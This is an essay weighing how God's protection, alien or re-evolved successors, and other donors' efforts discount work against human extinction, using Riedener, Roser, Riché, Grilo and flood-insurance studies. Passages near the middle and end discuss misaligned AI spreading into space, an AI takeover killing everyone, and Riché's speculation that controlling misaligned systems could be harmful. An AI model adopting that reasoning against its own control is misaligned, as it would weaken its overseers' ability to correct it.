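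One possible reason is that scripture promises survival but not safe roads. Riedener considers the flood promise and the idea that Christ's sacrifice would have been futile if humanity died out 2,000 years later. Neither gives him much confidence, because God has allowed all the misery in history and so might allow extinction too. Riedener also thinks many more passages in the Bible point towards extinction than promise an endless future. He cites Revelation 20, where the nations gather for battle shortly before the earth and the heavens disappear. This is weak evidence that people will destroy themselves, because fire from heaven consumes the armies in the next verse. Riedener also does not address the best argument for guaranteed survival, which is the creeds' claim that Christ will judge the living.

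If there is no guarantee, Riedener thinks people have a strict duty not to risk their own extinction carelessly. He bases this on the doctrine of double effect, which sometimes allows an action with a bad effect that the agent foresees but does not intend. For Aquinas, this depends on whether the good outweighs the harm and whether the harmful action is necessary to achieve it. Someone who kills by accident without having taken "due care" is still guilty in a sense. A lecturer who speeds over a pedestrian crossing to be on time for a meeting does not intend to hit anyone, but he has still done wrong. Riedener thinks humanity is behaving like the lecturer, since it could take precautions without giving up much of what people hope to gain from dangerous technologies.

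A duty to avoid causing harm differs from a duty to do good. The lecturer cannot make up for his driving by giving to the poor, and in Riedener's view humanity cannot make up for recklessness about extinction through other good works. The duty is also no weaker when the harm may be far in the future. Doing something that will kill a person in a thousand years is as wrong as doing something that will kill one next month. The revised version of Riedener's paper, a chapter in Roser, Riedener and Huppenbauer's *Effective Altruism and Religion* (2022), adds that non-believers could reach a similar conclusion from Kant's view that human beings are ends in themselves.

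It is harder to say what this duty requires of the donor with $100,000. Riedener focuses on what humanity should do collectively rather than on what each person should do. The duty clearly applies to a laboratory that makes dangerous pathogens. The donor has not made any, so paying for someone else's precautions looks more like charity. The duty is also weaker for asteroids and volcanoes, because Riedener thinks allowing natural extinction might be less serious than causing extinction ourselves.

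Due care also has a limit. A driver who has checked her brakes properly may spend the rest of the day on other good works, even though a second check would make an accident slightly less likely. Riedener thinks that humanity is still well short of this limit and that taking due care may leave considerably less for ordinary charity. But neither he nor Aquinas says exactly when people have done enough.

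### Whether partial trust makes sense

In *Control or surrender*, Roser says he thinks trust in God should affect how much Christians try to control. He collects biblical stories in which people deliberately leave some of their power unused. In one, God tells Gideon to go to war with only 300 of his 32,000 men. On this account, the other 31,700 could not have made victory more likely, because God had already decided it. Roser accepts that Christianity also encourages planning and action. Christians might reconcile this with trust by working like effective altruists while trusting inwardly in God, but he thinks this is only part of the answer, because serious trust must have some effect on what people do.

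He offers several reasons for giving up control, all of which he calls speculative. One is that God understands the world better than people do, so God may act well where they would fail, which raises s. Surrender might also protect ambitious people from exhaustion or teach them trust and humility, but these benefits don't affect s because they would exist even if God never prevented a catastrophe.

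In his longer chapter in the volume by Roser and colleagues, Roser suggests that some matters belong to God alone, perhaps including how long humanity lasts. If so, a Christian might leave extinction to God even if she thought he would allow it. Riedener starts from the similar idea that decisions about life and death belong to God, and infers that people must take great care not to cause extinction. The two conclusions are compatible for man-made risks, because a person can leave the length of human history to God while taking care not to cut it short herself. They differ for a natural danger such as an asteroid, where leaving the matter to God might mean doing nothing.

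Riedener calls Roser's position "unstable". In the 2021 paper, he was unsure whether Roser meant that Christians could reasonably check their brakes half as often as atheists. By 2022, he took Roser to mean that Christians could check their brakes somewhat less often and take considerably fewer precautions against existential risks. In both versions, Riedener holds that God's existence would require either full caution or none. He finds it hard to see why God would justify "a certain but only a certain trust" in the course of events.

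As a claim about expected benefits, this seems wrong. The formula gives a sensible answer for every value of s between 0 and 1, including for brakes. Suppose the expected harm from faulty brakes is H/n, where n is the number of checks a year, and each check costs c. If God prevents a fraction s of the accidents, the total expected cost is

cn + (1 − s)H/n,

which is lowest when n = √[(1 − s)H/c]. The results below assume that a driver who expects no help should check her brakes 12 times a year.

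| Safeguard strength (s) | Best number of checks a year |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 8.5 |
| 0.75 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 3.8 |
| 0.99 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 0 |

A driver who checks her brakes half as often as an atheist therefore acts as if God prevents three quarters of the accidents that faulty brakes would otherwise cause. That assumption may be far too optimistic, but it is coherent. The number of checks falls gradually as s rises and reaches zero only at s = 1.

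A believer could hold an intermediate value of s even if Riedener were right that God either leaves a danger entirely to people or removes it completely, because s would then reflect her uncertainty about which God will do.

Riedener's objection is more convincing as a demand for evidence. If brake faults kill believers as often as anyone else, there is little reason to use a high s on the roads. Whether believers take fewer precautions is a separate question. Extinction has no similar record, because nobody could survive to observe it. A Christian therefore has to base her s mostly on scripture and theology, and Roser and Riedener disagree about what these imply.

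His view is also more plausible if full caution is a duty. Suppose the driver has a surgeon in the car who could save half the pedestrians the car might hit. The surgeon halves the expected number of deaths from faulty brakes, but the driver still owes pedestrians a car with working brakes. They have a claim against her not to be exposed to serious danger that she could easily avoid, and the chance of rescue afterwards does not cancel it. If God were the rescuer instead of the surgeon, it is hard to see why the driver would owe them less.

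Even so, s still has some bearing on due care. Aquinas's test compares the good an action is meant to achieve with the harm it may cause, and Riedener thinks we should now interpret it in terms of expected value or something similar. A high s lowers the expected harm, so it could justify a risk that would otherwise be too great. But if a laboratory can develop the same vaccine by a safer method, the dangerous method is unnecessary whatever s is. Riedener also says it would be a form of pride to presume that no asteroid could wipe us out. A laboratory that relied on God to contain its pathogens seems open to the same criticism.

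Riedener may therefore be right about the effort that due care requires, and Roser about any effort beyond it. Suppose due care requires the world to spend $50 million a year on preventing an engineered pandemic, instead of the $10 million it spends in the earlier example. On Riedener's view, humanity owes the missing $40 million even if God is quite likely to help, and cannot meet the obligation by buying bed nets. Once it has spent the $50 million, further work competes with other good causes, and Roser's discount applies. Riedener thinks a limited trust like Roser's would arguably not undermine his practical conclusions.

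### Risks that God could avert only at a cost

Brennan's review also suggests that direct work might be valuable even if God is certain to prevent extinction, because the rescue itself might do harm. For example, God might allow civilisation to collapse because that is the only way to stop an engineered pandemic from killing everyone. He could prevent an asteroid impact much more easily, by keeping any sufficiently large asteroid away from the Earth. Brennan therefore asks whether Christians should concentrate on the risks that would force God into an unfortunate trade-off.

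To include this in the formula, let L be the loss from the catastrophe and C the loss from a successful rescue. The expected loss is then p[(1 − s)L + sC], and direct work that cuts p by a fraction f is worth

fp[(1 − s)L + sC].

If rescue involves no loss, the value of direct work falls to zero when rescue is certain (s = 1), as before. If rescue involves a tenth of the loss the catastrophe would, direct work keeps a tenth of its original value even at s = 1. At s = 0.9 it keeps 19%, compared with 10% when rescue involves no loss.

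The effect can be large enough to change the donor's decision. Her $100,000 lowers the chance of an extinction-level pandemic by about one in 100,000. Suppose she is certain that God would stop such a pandemic, but expects him to do so through a collapse that kills a billion people. Her donation then saves 10,000 lives in expectation, compared with at most 33 through global health. Pandemic work would still save more lives if more than about one in 300 such rescues killed that many people.

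It is hard to explain why an all-powerful God would ever have to accept such a trade-off. Aquinas held that God can do anything that does not involve a contradiction. A possible answer is that God wants to leave people free, and cannot both leave them free to build a weapon and ensure that they never build one. Wohlever Sánchez argues that the case for Christians to work on existential risk depends on free will. But God could divert an asteroid without limiting anyone's freedom.

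If God would hold back from preventing a catastrophe only to preserve human freedom, Christians have more reason to work on man-made risks than on natural ones. Secular people who accept Ord's very low estimate of natural risk would already agree. The argument might matter more for how Christians choose among man-made risks. God could stop an accidental laboratory leak without overriding anyone's decision, so they might give priority to preventing deliberate attacks. But he could also let an attacker release a virus and then make it harmless, so that the attacker's choice stayed free and nobody died.

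## Other civilisations or species as a replacement for humanity

If nobody stops a catastrophe, aliens or a new intelligent species on Earth might still do part of what humanity would have done. Such a replacement would not save anyone from the catastrophe, so it does not increase s, but it would make extinction less bad.

Let k be the extra value that others would produce because humanity was gone, as a share of the value that humanity would have produced. Preventing extinction gains only what the others would not have supplied, so it is worth (1 − k) of the usual figure. If V is the value of humanity's future, direct work that cuts p by a fraction f is worth

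fp(1 − s)(1 − k)V.

With s at 0.5 and k at 0.75, the result is an eighth of the figure with no outside help. Only value that would not exist if humanity survived counts towards k. A civilisation in a galaxy that people could never reach adds nothing to k, because it would produce the same value whether or not humanity survived.

Unlike s, k can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. If the replacements would do better than humanity, k is above 1 and preventing extinction makes the long-term future worse. If they would fill the space with suffering, k is negative and extinction is worse than it first seemed.

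The discount applies to the future, not to the 8 billion people alive now, because a replacement would not bring them back. Even if k is 1, the donor's one-in-100,000 reduction in risk saves 80,000 of them in expectation, compared with at most 33 people through global health. Someone who values humanity for its own sake, as in Riedener's Thomist argument, may not accept aliens as a replacement at all.

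### Riché's argument

The researcher Maxime Riché argued in 2025 that k is high, in a series of posts that begins with *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*. He addresses people who care most about the distant future and are impartial between species. A space-faring civilisation is one that spreads beyond its own star system and uses the matter and energy it finds. The argument has four steps:

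1. Other space-faring civilisations would eventually take most of the resources that humanity would have used (the Civ-Saturation Hypothesis).
2. They would produce about as much value from each unit of resources as humanity would (the Civ-Similarity Hypothesis).
3. It therefore makes little difference to the total whether humanity becomes a space-faring civilisation (the Existence Neutrality Hypothesis).
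4. Impartial people should put less effort into making sure that humanity spreads, and more into making its civilisation a good one if it does.

In the formula, k is the share of resources that others would recover, multiplied by the value they would get from each unit relative to humanity.

### Where the 84% comes from

Riché estimates that other civilisations would recover 84% or more of the resources humanity would otherwise have claimed. He took this figure from Tristan Cook's model of how often civilisations arise and how they spread until they meet one another, rather than from a new simulation. His more conservative figure, 64%, comes from an earlier model by Lukas Finnveden. In that model, a civilisation like ours gets about 5% of the universe it can reach, and 36% of that share would go unused if the civilisation did not exist.

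These figures are averages over many possible universes, because nobody knows how common civilisations are. If they are very rare, humanity is alone in the region it can reach and nobody would replace it, but if they are common, neighbours would take nearly all of that region. The result depends on how much weight each possibility gets, and decision theory affects those weights.

Under causal decision theory, people judge a choice by what it causes. On that view, Riché thinks the recovered share is probably below 1% using Finnveden's model and below 50% using Cook's. Under evidential decision theory, people also consider what a choice indicates about similar agents, even if the choice cannot affect them. In a large enough universe, the donor has exact copies on planets just like Earth who will decide as she does, so if she funds pandemic prevention, that is evidence that they all do. A universe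 with more civilisations contains more of her copies, so more depends on her decision there, and that universe gets more weight.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose two kinds of universe are equally likely.

| | Empty universe | Crowded universe |
|---|---|---|
| Relative number of the donor's copies | 1 | 100 |
| Resources humanity would use | 100 | 50 |
| Resources others would recover after extinction | 0 | 45 |

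If the donor counts only her own effects, aliens recover 45 of every 150 units at stake, or 30%. If she also counts the effects of her copies, aliens recover 4,500 of every 5,100 units, or 88%, even though the aliens are the same in both cases. Counting copies gives more weight to crowded universes, but this weight does not keep growing as universes become more crowded, because an exact copy of the donor must also see no aliens, and few civilisations in a very crowded universe would see none.

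Riché thinks someone unsure which decision theory is right should mostly follow evidential decision theory, because far more is at stake according to that theory if they have a great many copies. He concedes that adding up the stakes across the two theories in this way is not fully rigorous. Under the parliamentary model, equal confidence in the two theories would instead give an average of at most 67% on Cook's figures.

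The argument may still apply to someone who rejects evidential decision theory. Finnveden reached the same weighting through the self-indication assumption, the principle that people should consider hypotheses more likely if they imply more observers like themselves. A causal decision theorist who accepts that principle also gives extra weight to crowded universes. Someone who rejects both evidential decision theory and the self-indication assumption has much less reason to expect that others would take over humanity's share.

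Riché says "or more" partly because the donor's choice may also be evidence about people who are only roughly like her, which would give crowded universes more weight. On the other hand, other civilisations might arrive much later than humanity would have, and some of the resources could have decayed by then.

### From 84% of resources to a 75% cut in value

The 84% figure covers only resources, not what the aliens would do with them. On that question, Riché starts from the principle of mediocrity, which holds that without evidence that humanity is unusual, people should expect its civilisation to be about as good as any other. He also suggests that only certain sorts of species can build a space-faring civilisation, so those that succeed may resemble one another. He guesses that other civilisations would produce 95% to 99% as much value per unit of resources as humanity's would.

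To work out the consequences, he uses a more cautious 90%. Multiplying this by 84% gives about 0.76, which he rounds to 0.75, so he claims that work against extinction might lose 75% of its value. This figure is an illustration, because the 84% is a model-based estimate but the 90% is a guess. If aliens would produce only half as much value per unit, k would be 0.42 and work against extinction would keep more than half of its original value.

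The earlier writers whom Riché quotes disagree about whether aliens, or another species from Earth, would do as well as humanity. Brian Tomasik thought humanity's replacements would plausibly be less compassionate, because humans value compassion unusually highly. Simon Knutsson pointed out to him that a species has to cooperate to colonise space, which might favour peaceful species. Tomasik answered that authoritarian rule, or strong loyalty within a group, could also prevent infighting. Anthony DiGiovanni noted that humans have extended moral concern to strangers and partly to animals, but have also committed genocides and built factory farms. He doubted any argument here could be robust, since humanity is the only example we have.

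Riché thinks this uncertainty brings the civilisations' expected values closer together, because nobody can tell which civilisation would be better. That follows if the doubts are balanced, but Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz give a reason why they may not be. What people would value after careful reflection probably depends partly on human culture and the structure of the human brain, so a human civilisation is more likely to pursue those values. This argument is strongest if there are no moral facts for different species to discover. If there are, and intelligent species tend to discover and act on them, it is easier to believe that the expected values are similar.

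### Which work loses value and which gains

If another civilisation could replace humanity, work to prevent extinction from nuclear war or an engineered pandemic loses the most value, because it mainly raises the chance that humanity has a space-faring future at all. Work on how a surviving civilisation behaves keeps its value, because if humanity spreads through space and does little good there, it still occupies the space and aliens cannot make up for the failure.

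This makes AI alignment especially important in Riché's model. Alignment means that the AI systems guiding a future civilisation pursue good values. An aligned civilisation is worth 1, a misaligned one is worth 0, and extinction leaves k times the average value of the civilisation humanity would have built. In his optimistic scenario, the chance of alignment is 50%. An aligned civilisation always spreads into space and a misaligned one does so half the time, so two thirds of humanity's space-faring futures are good. The results below show the value of equal effort on four kinds of work, as a percentage of the best option.

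| Kind of work | No replacement (k = 0) | k = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing extinction by nuclear war or pandemic | 56% | 14% |
| Making a space-faring civilisation more likely to be aligned | 100% | 100% |
| Stopping misaligned AI from spreading into space | 0% | 56% |
| AI safety work split evenly between survival and alignment | 78% | 57% |

In this model, stopping a misaligned AI from spreading is useful only if there are aliens who might use the resources well, since without them the resources would go to waste either way. Riché suggests giving early AI systems an active preference against colonising space, which their developers could remove later if they had kept control. He calls this sort of work "Plan B".

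The model assumes that the same effort produces the same progress in each area, except that probabilities near 50% are easier to change. If preventing pandemics is much easier than aligning AI, pandemic work could still be the higher priority.

Replacement can also make preventing extinction harmful in some worlds. In the optimistic scenario, the expected value after extinction is 0.75 × 2/3 = 0.5. If someone prevents extinction in a world so badly run that its civilisation would have only a one-in-ten chance of being aligned if it spread, the expected value falls from 0.5 to 0.1. This is Trammell's question about which worlds direct work saves, except that the saved future must now be better than the aliens', not just better than nothing. Riché raises the possibility that some AI safety work, such as preventing misuse or controlling misaligned systems, is harmful in this way, but calls it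 speculative.

A 75% cut, like a safeguard strength of 0.75, puts bed nets ahead only if work to prevent extinction was less than four times as effective before the cut. Bostrom's figures give extinction work a far larger lead than that. The cut matters more to someone comparing work on survival with the work on Flourishing that MacAskill recommends in *Better Futures*, because work on Flourishing does not necessarily lose value when k rises.

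### Whether people can steer their own future

Riché put his hypotheses to Tremlett's symposium in March 2025, during the EA Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week*. Tyler John, an AI researcher and adviser to philanthropists, thought it plausible that others would take the resources, if any are within reach. But he found the similarity hypothesis implausible because he has at least some control over what humans do and none over what aliens do, so he can steer the human future towards what he judges best. He also thinks the best futures are far better than middling ones, so steering could matter a great deal.

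Riché replied that similarity concerns the expected value of a whole civilisation, not how much anyone can change it. John said he had not misunderstood, and asked whether letting aliens take over was much different from building a misaligned AI and releasing it. Riché thought it was very different, because an alien civilisation would face the same AI alignment problem as humanity and might solve it, whereas with a misaligned AI, alignment has by definition already failed.

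Humanity's ability to steer its future lowers k only if humanity steers better than aliens, who can presumably steer their own futures too. If people could expect to double the value of their future while aliens stayed at the average, the similarity figure would fall from 1 to 0.5. With 84% of resources recovered, k would then fall from 0.84 to 0.42.

John's objection also doesn't restore the priority of preventing extinction. He expects a space-faring humanity to achieve only about 0.0001% of all possible value by default. A one-percentage-point increase in the chance of making the best use of 1% of the universe would then be worth 100 times as much as avoiding extinction. He and Riché reach similar conclusions about priorities, although they disagree about aliens.

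MacAskill was sympathetic to the idea of mediocrity and said it had been one of his reasons for favouring work on the quality of the future over preventing total extinction. But he thought a strict version was hard to combine with the belief that people can change how good the future is. Suppose humanity's future is worth V, and people could raise it to V+ or let it fall to V−. It seems arbitrary to say that an alien future is worth exactly V rather than V+ or V−. He thought people should compare humanity's prospects with those of a randomly chosen civilisation, and might reasonably conclude that humanity's are quite a bit better or worse.

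Riché answered that this is probably not a big problem if the possible values differ by less than about 1%. He thought the difference would become large only if people were much surer of the effects of their actions, for example when choosing the values of the first superintelligent AI.

This answer preserves similarity but undermines the recommendation to improve the future's quality. If everyone working together could change V by less than 1%, that work would achieve little, whereas eliminating a 10% risk of extinction would be worth 2.5% of V even with k at 0.75. A better reply would be that people can change the future a great deal, but that other civilisations have the same opportunity and take it about as often. The average alien future could then be worth about as much as humanity's. But improving humanity's prospects would also make its survival more valuable, so the discount would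 shrink.

MacAskill also asked whether replacement could reduce the value of preventing extinction by more than a factor of ten. Riché agreed that, on present estimates, it could not. He said a larger reduction would require evidence that intelligent life is much more common than his best guess, or that another civilisation would soon appear on Earth.

In an earlier exchange with Toby Ord that Riché quotes, MacAskill suggested that someone could reasonably give a 90% chance to aliens settling the systems humanity would have settled, and the same chance to a technological species evolving on Earth after humans. If the two are independent, the chance of at least one replacement is 99%. But Ord thought it more likely that humanity is alone in the part of the universe it can affect, though he considered the alternative quite plausible.

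Michael St Jules, another participant in the symposium, does not think it good to create happy people for their own sake, but does want to help those who will exist anyway. On this view, the absence of a human future is not much of a loss, so aliens would have little to replace. Aliens may still matter, because people could help them, harm them or take resources they would have used. MacAskill pointed out that leaving those resources alone would benefit particular individuals, since what people do today does not affect which aliens will exist.

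### Whether intelligence would evolve again on Earth

A successor species on Earth could replace humanity even if no aliens are within reach, and this argument does not depend on evidential decision theory. MacAskill distinguishes human extinction from total extinction, in which no intelligent life from Earth remains. He puts the chance of passing the point of no return for total extinction this century at around 1% to 5%. He has in mind an event that kills humans and most other mammals, after which no species capable of technology evolves again.

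Vasco Grilo, who writes about catastrophic risks on the EA Forum, is much more confident of recovery. He considered a repeat of the mass extinction 66 million years ago, which wiped out most of the dinosaurs. That event came 66 million years before humanity, so he took this as the average time for an intelligent species to evolve if nothing interrupts it. He used the same average for the time until another such impact, which makes it equally likely that the species or the next impact comes first, and doubled the expected wait to 132 million years. He also assumed that the wait follows an exponential distribution, meaning that success is equally likely in every year, and that Earth stays habitable for another billion years. The chance that intelligence never returns is then

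e^(−1,000/132) ≈ 0.05%.

The calculation is correct, but the result changes greatly with the inputs. A commenter replying to Grilo thought rising heat would make Earth uninhabitable for intelligent life within 100 to 500 million years. The average wait is even less certain.

| Average wait (years) | Time available (years) | Chance that intelligence never returns |
|---|---|---|
| 132 million | 1 billion | 0.05% |
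| 132 million | 500 million | 2.3% |
| 132 million | 100 million | 47% |
| 500 million | 1 billion | 14% |
| 5 billion | 1 billion | 82% |

The 66 million years come from a single case, and any species able to make the estimate will find that intelligence evolved in its own past, however rarely that happens. Grilo's method also gives a very different answer for a disaster that spared chimpanzees. Using the 5.5 million years since their ancestors separated from ours, he got a chance of failure of about one in 10^79. He added that the true figure is higher because the model may be wrong, and the same is true of his 0.05% estimate. If there is a 20% chance that human intelligence was a one-off accident, the chance of failure is at least 20%, almost 400 times that estimate.

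The commenter gave sexual selection as an example of how such an accident could happen. If our ancestors became so intelligent because they preferred clever mates, other species might never do the same. Grilo replied that there is little data for testing such theories, so he gives significant weight to how long the change took last time.

Biologists and philosophers also disagree about whether something like human intelligence would evolve again. Mogensen said at the symposium that he found it reasonably plausible that evolution would not again produce a culture that builds up technology over generations. The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris thinks human-level intelligence is the sort of trait that evolution tends to reach repeatedly, according to Big Think. In the same article, Ord accepts that re-evolution is a kind of safety net but calls it "a much smaller chance than people imagine".

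Some of the evidence concerns a different question, which is how likely intelligence was to evolve in the first place. *An astronomer calculated that Earth's intelligent life is probably 'rare'* describes an analysis of what would happen if Earth's history began again. It found that life would probably start quickly but that intelligence might not reappear. *Is intelligent life a 'once in a universe' likelihood?* (2025), an article republished by the Genetic Literacy Project, is more optimistic. It disputes the popular model in which intelligence required a series of very unlikely steps, and argues that life and Earth's surface developed together in a way that made humanlike intelligence more likely.

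The difficulty of evolving intelligence is a stronger reason to doubt that aliens exist than to doubt that a successor could evolve on Earth, because a new planet has to go through every step and Earth does not. Suppose intelligence requires seven innovations, including complex cells, animals and skeletons, and each has a 10% chance. A new planet would have a one in 10 million chance of producing intelligence. If a pandemic killed only humans, Earth would still have the first six innovations, so the chance would be one in ten. Someone could therefore expect no aliens to replace humanity and still give a successor on Earth a fair chance.

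A new intelligent species might still not achieve what humanity would have. The commenter pointed out that people may have used up the most accessible fossil fuels, phosphorus and nuclear fuel, which could leave the new species unable to get off the planet. It would also face its own dangerous technologies. Grilo thought these were good points but gave them little weight, because he considers the catastrophes extremely unlikely. That is a reason to worry less about extinction in general, but it doesn't change k. If a new species has a 90% chance of evolving, a 50% chance of surviving long enough to spread into space and 90% of humanity's value if it does, k is about 0.4.

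Re-evolution would not reduce the cost of every catastrophe equally. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a pandemic that kills only humans, and that the expected value of whatever replaces them is 95% of the value of humanity's future. The expected loss is 0.05% of that future's value. An event that killed every large land animal would be harder to recover from. If its probability is 0.01% and the expected replacement is worth half as much as humanity's future, the expected loss is 0.005%. The pandemic is 100 times as likely as the other event, but its expected loss is only ten times as large.

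Grilo notes that an AI that killed everyone and stayed in control would probably not let another species take over. A 1% risk of that is an expected loss of up to 1% of humanity's future, 20 times the expected loss from the equally likely pandemic. The loss would be smaller if the AI created something valuable itself. MacAskill thinks there is at least an 80% chance that an AI takeover would result in many conscious AIs. Colbourn, the moratorium campaigner, expects a single system that is not conscious and values nothing that people value. On his view, AI would leave no replacement for humanity and would prevent one from evolving.

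## Whether people do less when they expect to be rescued

When a donor leaves pandemic prevention to other people, someone else is also relying on her. If everyone in her position moves their money to global health for the same reason, the help each expected will disappear. Discounting a risk because others are working on it can therefore be sound for one person and still do harm when a whole community does it. But a community that ignores real outside help will overspend on dangers that others would have stopped.

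People cut back on direct work for different reasons. A donor is justified in switching from pandemic prevention to malaria if pandemic prevention already has enough funders. A donor is free-riding if she thinks the work is worth its cost but keeps her money because others will pay for protection she will share. She is overconfident if she relies on a higher s than the evidence supports.

### How careful donors can leave a gap

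Suppose several foundations share values, and any one of them could pay for a pandemic programme that needs only one funder. The programme would do ten times as much good as the next-best grant. By the earlier threshold, each foundation should fund it unless the chance that another will is above 90%. If the foundations cannot communicate and all reason alike, their beliefs about that chance are accurate only when it is exactly 90%.

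| Number of foundations | Chance that each one funds the programme | Chance that nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 1% |
| 10 | 23% | 7.7% |
| 100 | 2.3% | 9.8% |

The gap grows with the number of possible funders, even though these foundations are unselfish and right about the odds. Overconfidence widens it further, and if each foundation is 95% sure that another will pay, none of them pays. A few phone calls between the foundations would solve both problems.

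God would not help less because donors relied on that help, unless God acts only through those donors. All Christians could therefore apply Roser's discount at the same time without reducing the help. But if no help were coming, they would all be making the same mistake, and no one's extra caution would offset it.

### The collective-risk experiment

In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008) tested whether groups would pay to prevent a shared loss. They put students into 30 groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, a player could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund, and the group needed to raise €120, or €20 per player. If it reached the target, everyone kept the money they had not paid in, and the fund bought a newspaper advertisement about climate change. If it fell short,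 the players had a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing their remaining money, depending on the condition.

The chance of keeping the money after failing works like an outside safeguard, with an s of 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9.

| Chance of loss if the group fails | Each player keeps if all pay €20 | Each player keeps on average if nobody pays | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
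| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

At 10%, paying nothing was the better bet for both the group and each player, at least if they cared only about money, so the failure of all ten groups is not evidence of free-riding. At 50%, the two strategies were worth the same on average, but paying was riskier because someone who put €20 into a group that failed would keep only €10 on average.

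The group was clearly better off reaching the target only at 90%, and even then half the groups missed it, mostly by a small amount. A player in this condition could gain by paying nothing if she thought the others would cover her share. Even if paying €20 guaranteed success, she would keep more on average by paying nothing if there was more than a 44% chance that the others would make up the difference.

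Anna Dreber, who co-wrote a commentary on the experiment, told the news agency IPS that groups that failed could learn to do better by playing again. Humanity could not learn from extinction in this way. Dreber also warned that people will not cooperate if someone misleads them into thinking the risk is small.

### When nobody knows how much is enough

The players knew that €120 would make them safe. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* reports a later experiment in which this kind of knowledge made a large difference. Groups almost always avoided the dangerous threshold when they knew where it lay, even if they were unsure how much damage crossing it would do, but cooperation collapsed when they were unsure of its location.

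An invented version of the Milinski game shows why. Suppose five of the six players have paid €20 each, and players have a 90% chance of losing the money they kept if the group misses its target. If the target is €120, the sixth player keeps €20 by paying her share, but only €4 on average if she pays nothing. Now suppose the target is equally likely to be any amount from €60 to €180. Her €20 raises the chance of success only from a third to a half, so she keeps €11 on average if she pays and €16 if she does not. Every player has the same incentive, but if they all pay nothing, they keep an average of only €4 each.

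Work to prevent extinction is closer to the version with an unknown target. Nobody knows how much pandemic prevention would be enough, and a donation usually makes a catastrophe only slightly less likely. Free-riding should therefore be more tempting than it was in Milinski's experiment.

*Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* describes an experiment in which groups did better when players could tell each other how they felt and what they expected. Communicating made no difference to committed free riders, but it helped cooperative players keep going when their group had fallen behind.

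The timing of the benefit matters too. The Max Planck Society's *People don't put a high value on climate protection* describes a game in which groups that gave away more than half of their starting money earned a bonus of €45 per player. When the bonus would instead fund tree planting, which would mostly benefit later generations, every group failed to give enough to earn it. This suggests that concern for future people may not be enough to fund direct work. It also shows that people may contribute too little even when they do not expect a rescue.

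### Disaster aid and flood protection

Floods provide evidence from outside the laboratory, because many governments help households whose homes flood. Economists use the term "charity hazard" for skipping insurance or other precautions in the expectation of such help. The evidence that people do this is mixed.

In *Flood Insurance Market Penetration and Expectations of Disaster Assistance*, Landry, Turner and Petrolia (2021) studied 548 households near the US Gulf Coast. Those that thought they would be eligible for government grants to repair their homes were 25% to 42% less likely to have flood insurance. The paper estimates that this effect, known as charity hazard, could account for 817,000 uninsured homes across the United States.

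An earlier study by Petrolia, Landry and a third economist used the same survey and found the opposite, that people who expected aid were more likely to be insured. The newer paper excludes households that might have received aid before, because recipients must buy insurance to remain eligible. It also uses the local history of aid and political representation to isolate differences in expectations that a household's own insurance decisions did not cause. This is a better test than a simple correlation, but it assumes that these local differences affect insurance only through what people expect. A history of disasters might also persuade people to insure, which would hide some of the charity hazard.

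Andor, Osberghaus and Simora (2017), in *Natural Disasters and Governmental Aid*, analysed 6,100 survey responses from German homeowners. In flood-prone areas, those who expected aid from public institutions or charities were about 9 percentage points less likely to have flood insurance. Elsewhere, there was no reliable difference in insurance coverage. But across all areas, people who expected aid were almost 5 percentage points more likely to have taken a physical precaution, such as fitting a valve to stop sewage from backing up into the house.

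The authors suggest that this is because German governments often give aid only to uninsured households, so buying insurance can make people ineligible for aid, while installing a valve does not. They do not claim that expecting aid causes either difference. The insurance result also relies on the 7.5% of respondents who lived in flood-prone areas.

Physical protection is a closer parallel to direct work than insurance is, because it reduces the damage rather than paying for it afterwards. Other studies of physical protection also disagree about whether people do less when they expect help. A review by Landry and his co-authors cites evidence that New York homeowners who expected federal aid were less likely to raise their homes above flood level. Another study in the review found that German homeowners who expected government help took more precautions, but highly educated, risk-averse tenants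 who expected it took fewer.

Studies of the aid that governments actually pay find smaller effects on insurance. Kousky, Michel-Kerjan and Raschky (2018), in *Does federal disaster assistance crowd out flood insurance?*, found that US disaster grants reduced average coverage the following year by $4,000 to $5,000, or about 3%. They found no change in the number of people with insurance, probably because grant recipients must buy it, and no consistent effect from government loans. The average flood grant was $2,984, less than the coverage households gave up. That might reflect overconfidence, although few households would claim their full coverage. *Role of Post-Disaster Federal Payouts on Flood Insurance in the US* reports a 5.2% increase in the number of policies in the year after a county received federal payments, which the same requirement might explain.

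Aid also gives people money, which can affect them more than the expectation of future help. Bin Khalid and Mattsson (2026), in *Do disaster-relief cash transfers trap people in risky areas*, studied payments that Pakistan's government made after the 2010 floods. Recipients were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to expect government help in a future disaster, which gave them a reason to stay in dangerous places. But the cash also made it easier to move. In flooded villages, the two effects seem to have cancelled out, and recipients were 33 percentage points more likely to say they had improved their housing.

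Some of the clearest evidence of complacency concerns responsibility rather than money. *It's not just risk—it's responsibility* (Sirenko and Filatova, 2026) compared surveys of Dutch households from 2020 and 2023. Intentions to protect homes fell by 11.6 points despite a major flood in 2021, while the view that flood risk was the government's responsibility rose by 12 points. By 2023, people's views about responsibility predicted their intentions better than flood experience or worry did. But only 2% to 5% had actually taken the measures, so behaviour could not have declined much.

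Governments may also do less to prepare for disasters when they expect help. According to *Solving Congress's Samaritan's Dilemma*, Paul Raschky and Manijeh Schwindt studied 5,089 natural disasters in 81 developing countries and found that past foreign aid weakened countries' incentives to protect themselves.

People may cut back less on precautions when they don't know the odds of being rescued. In an experiment by Robinson, Botzen and Zhou (2019), people bought less flood insurance when government compensation was certain or had a known probability, but they did not cut back in the same way when the probability was unknown. Since nobody knows the odds that God or a government would prevent extinction, people might reduce their own efforts to prevent it by less than the formula implies.

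### Religious belief and precaution

Barker and Bearce (2013) found in *End-Times Theology, the Shadow of the Future, and Public Resistance* that believing in the Second Coming reduced Americans' probability of strongly supporting government action on climate change by about 12%, after adjusting for other differences between respondents.

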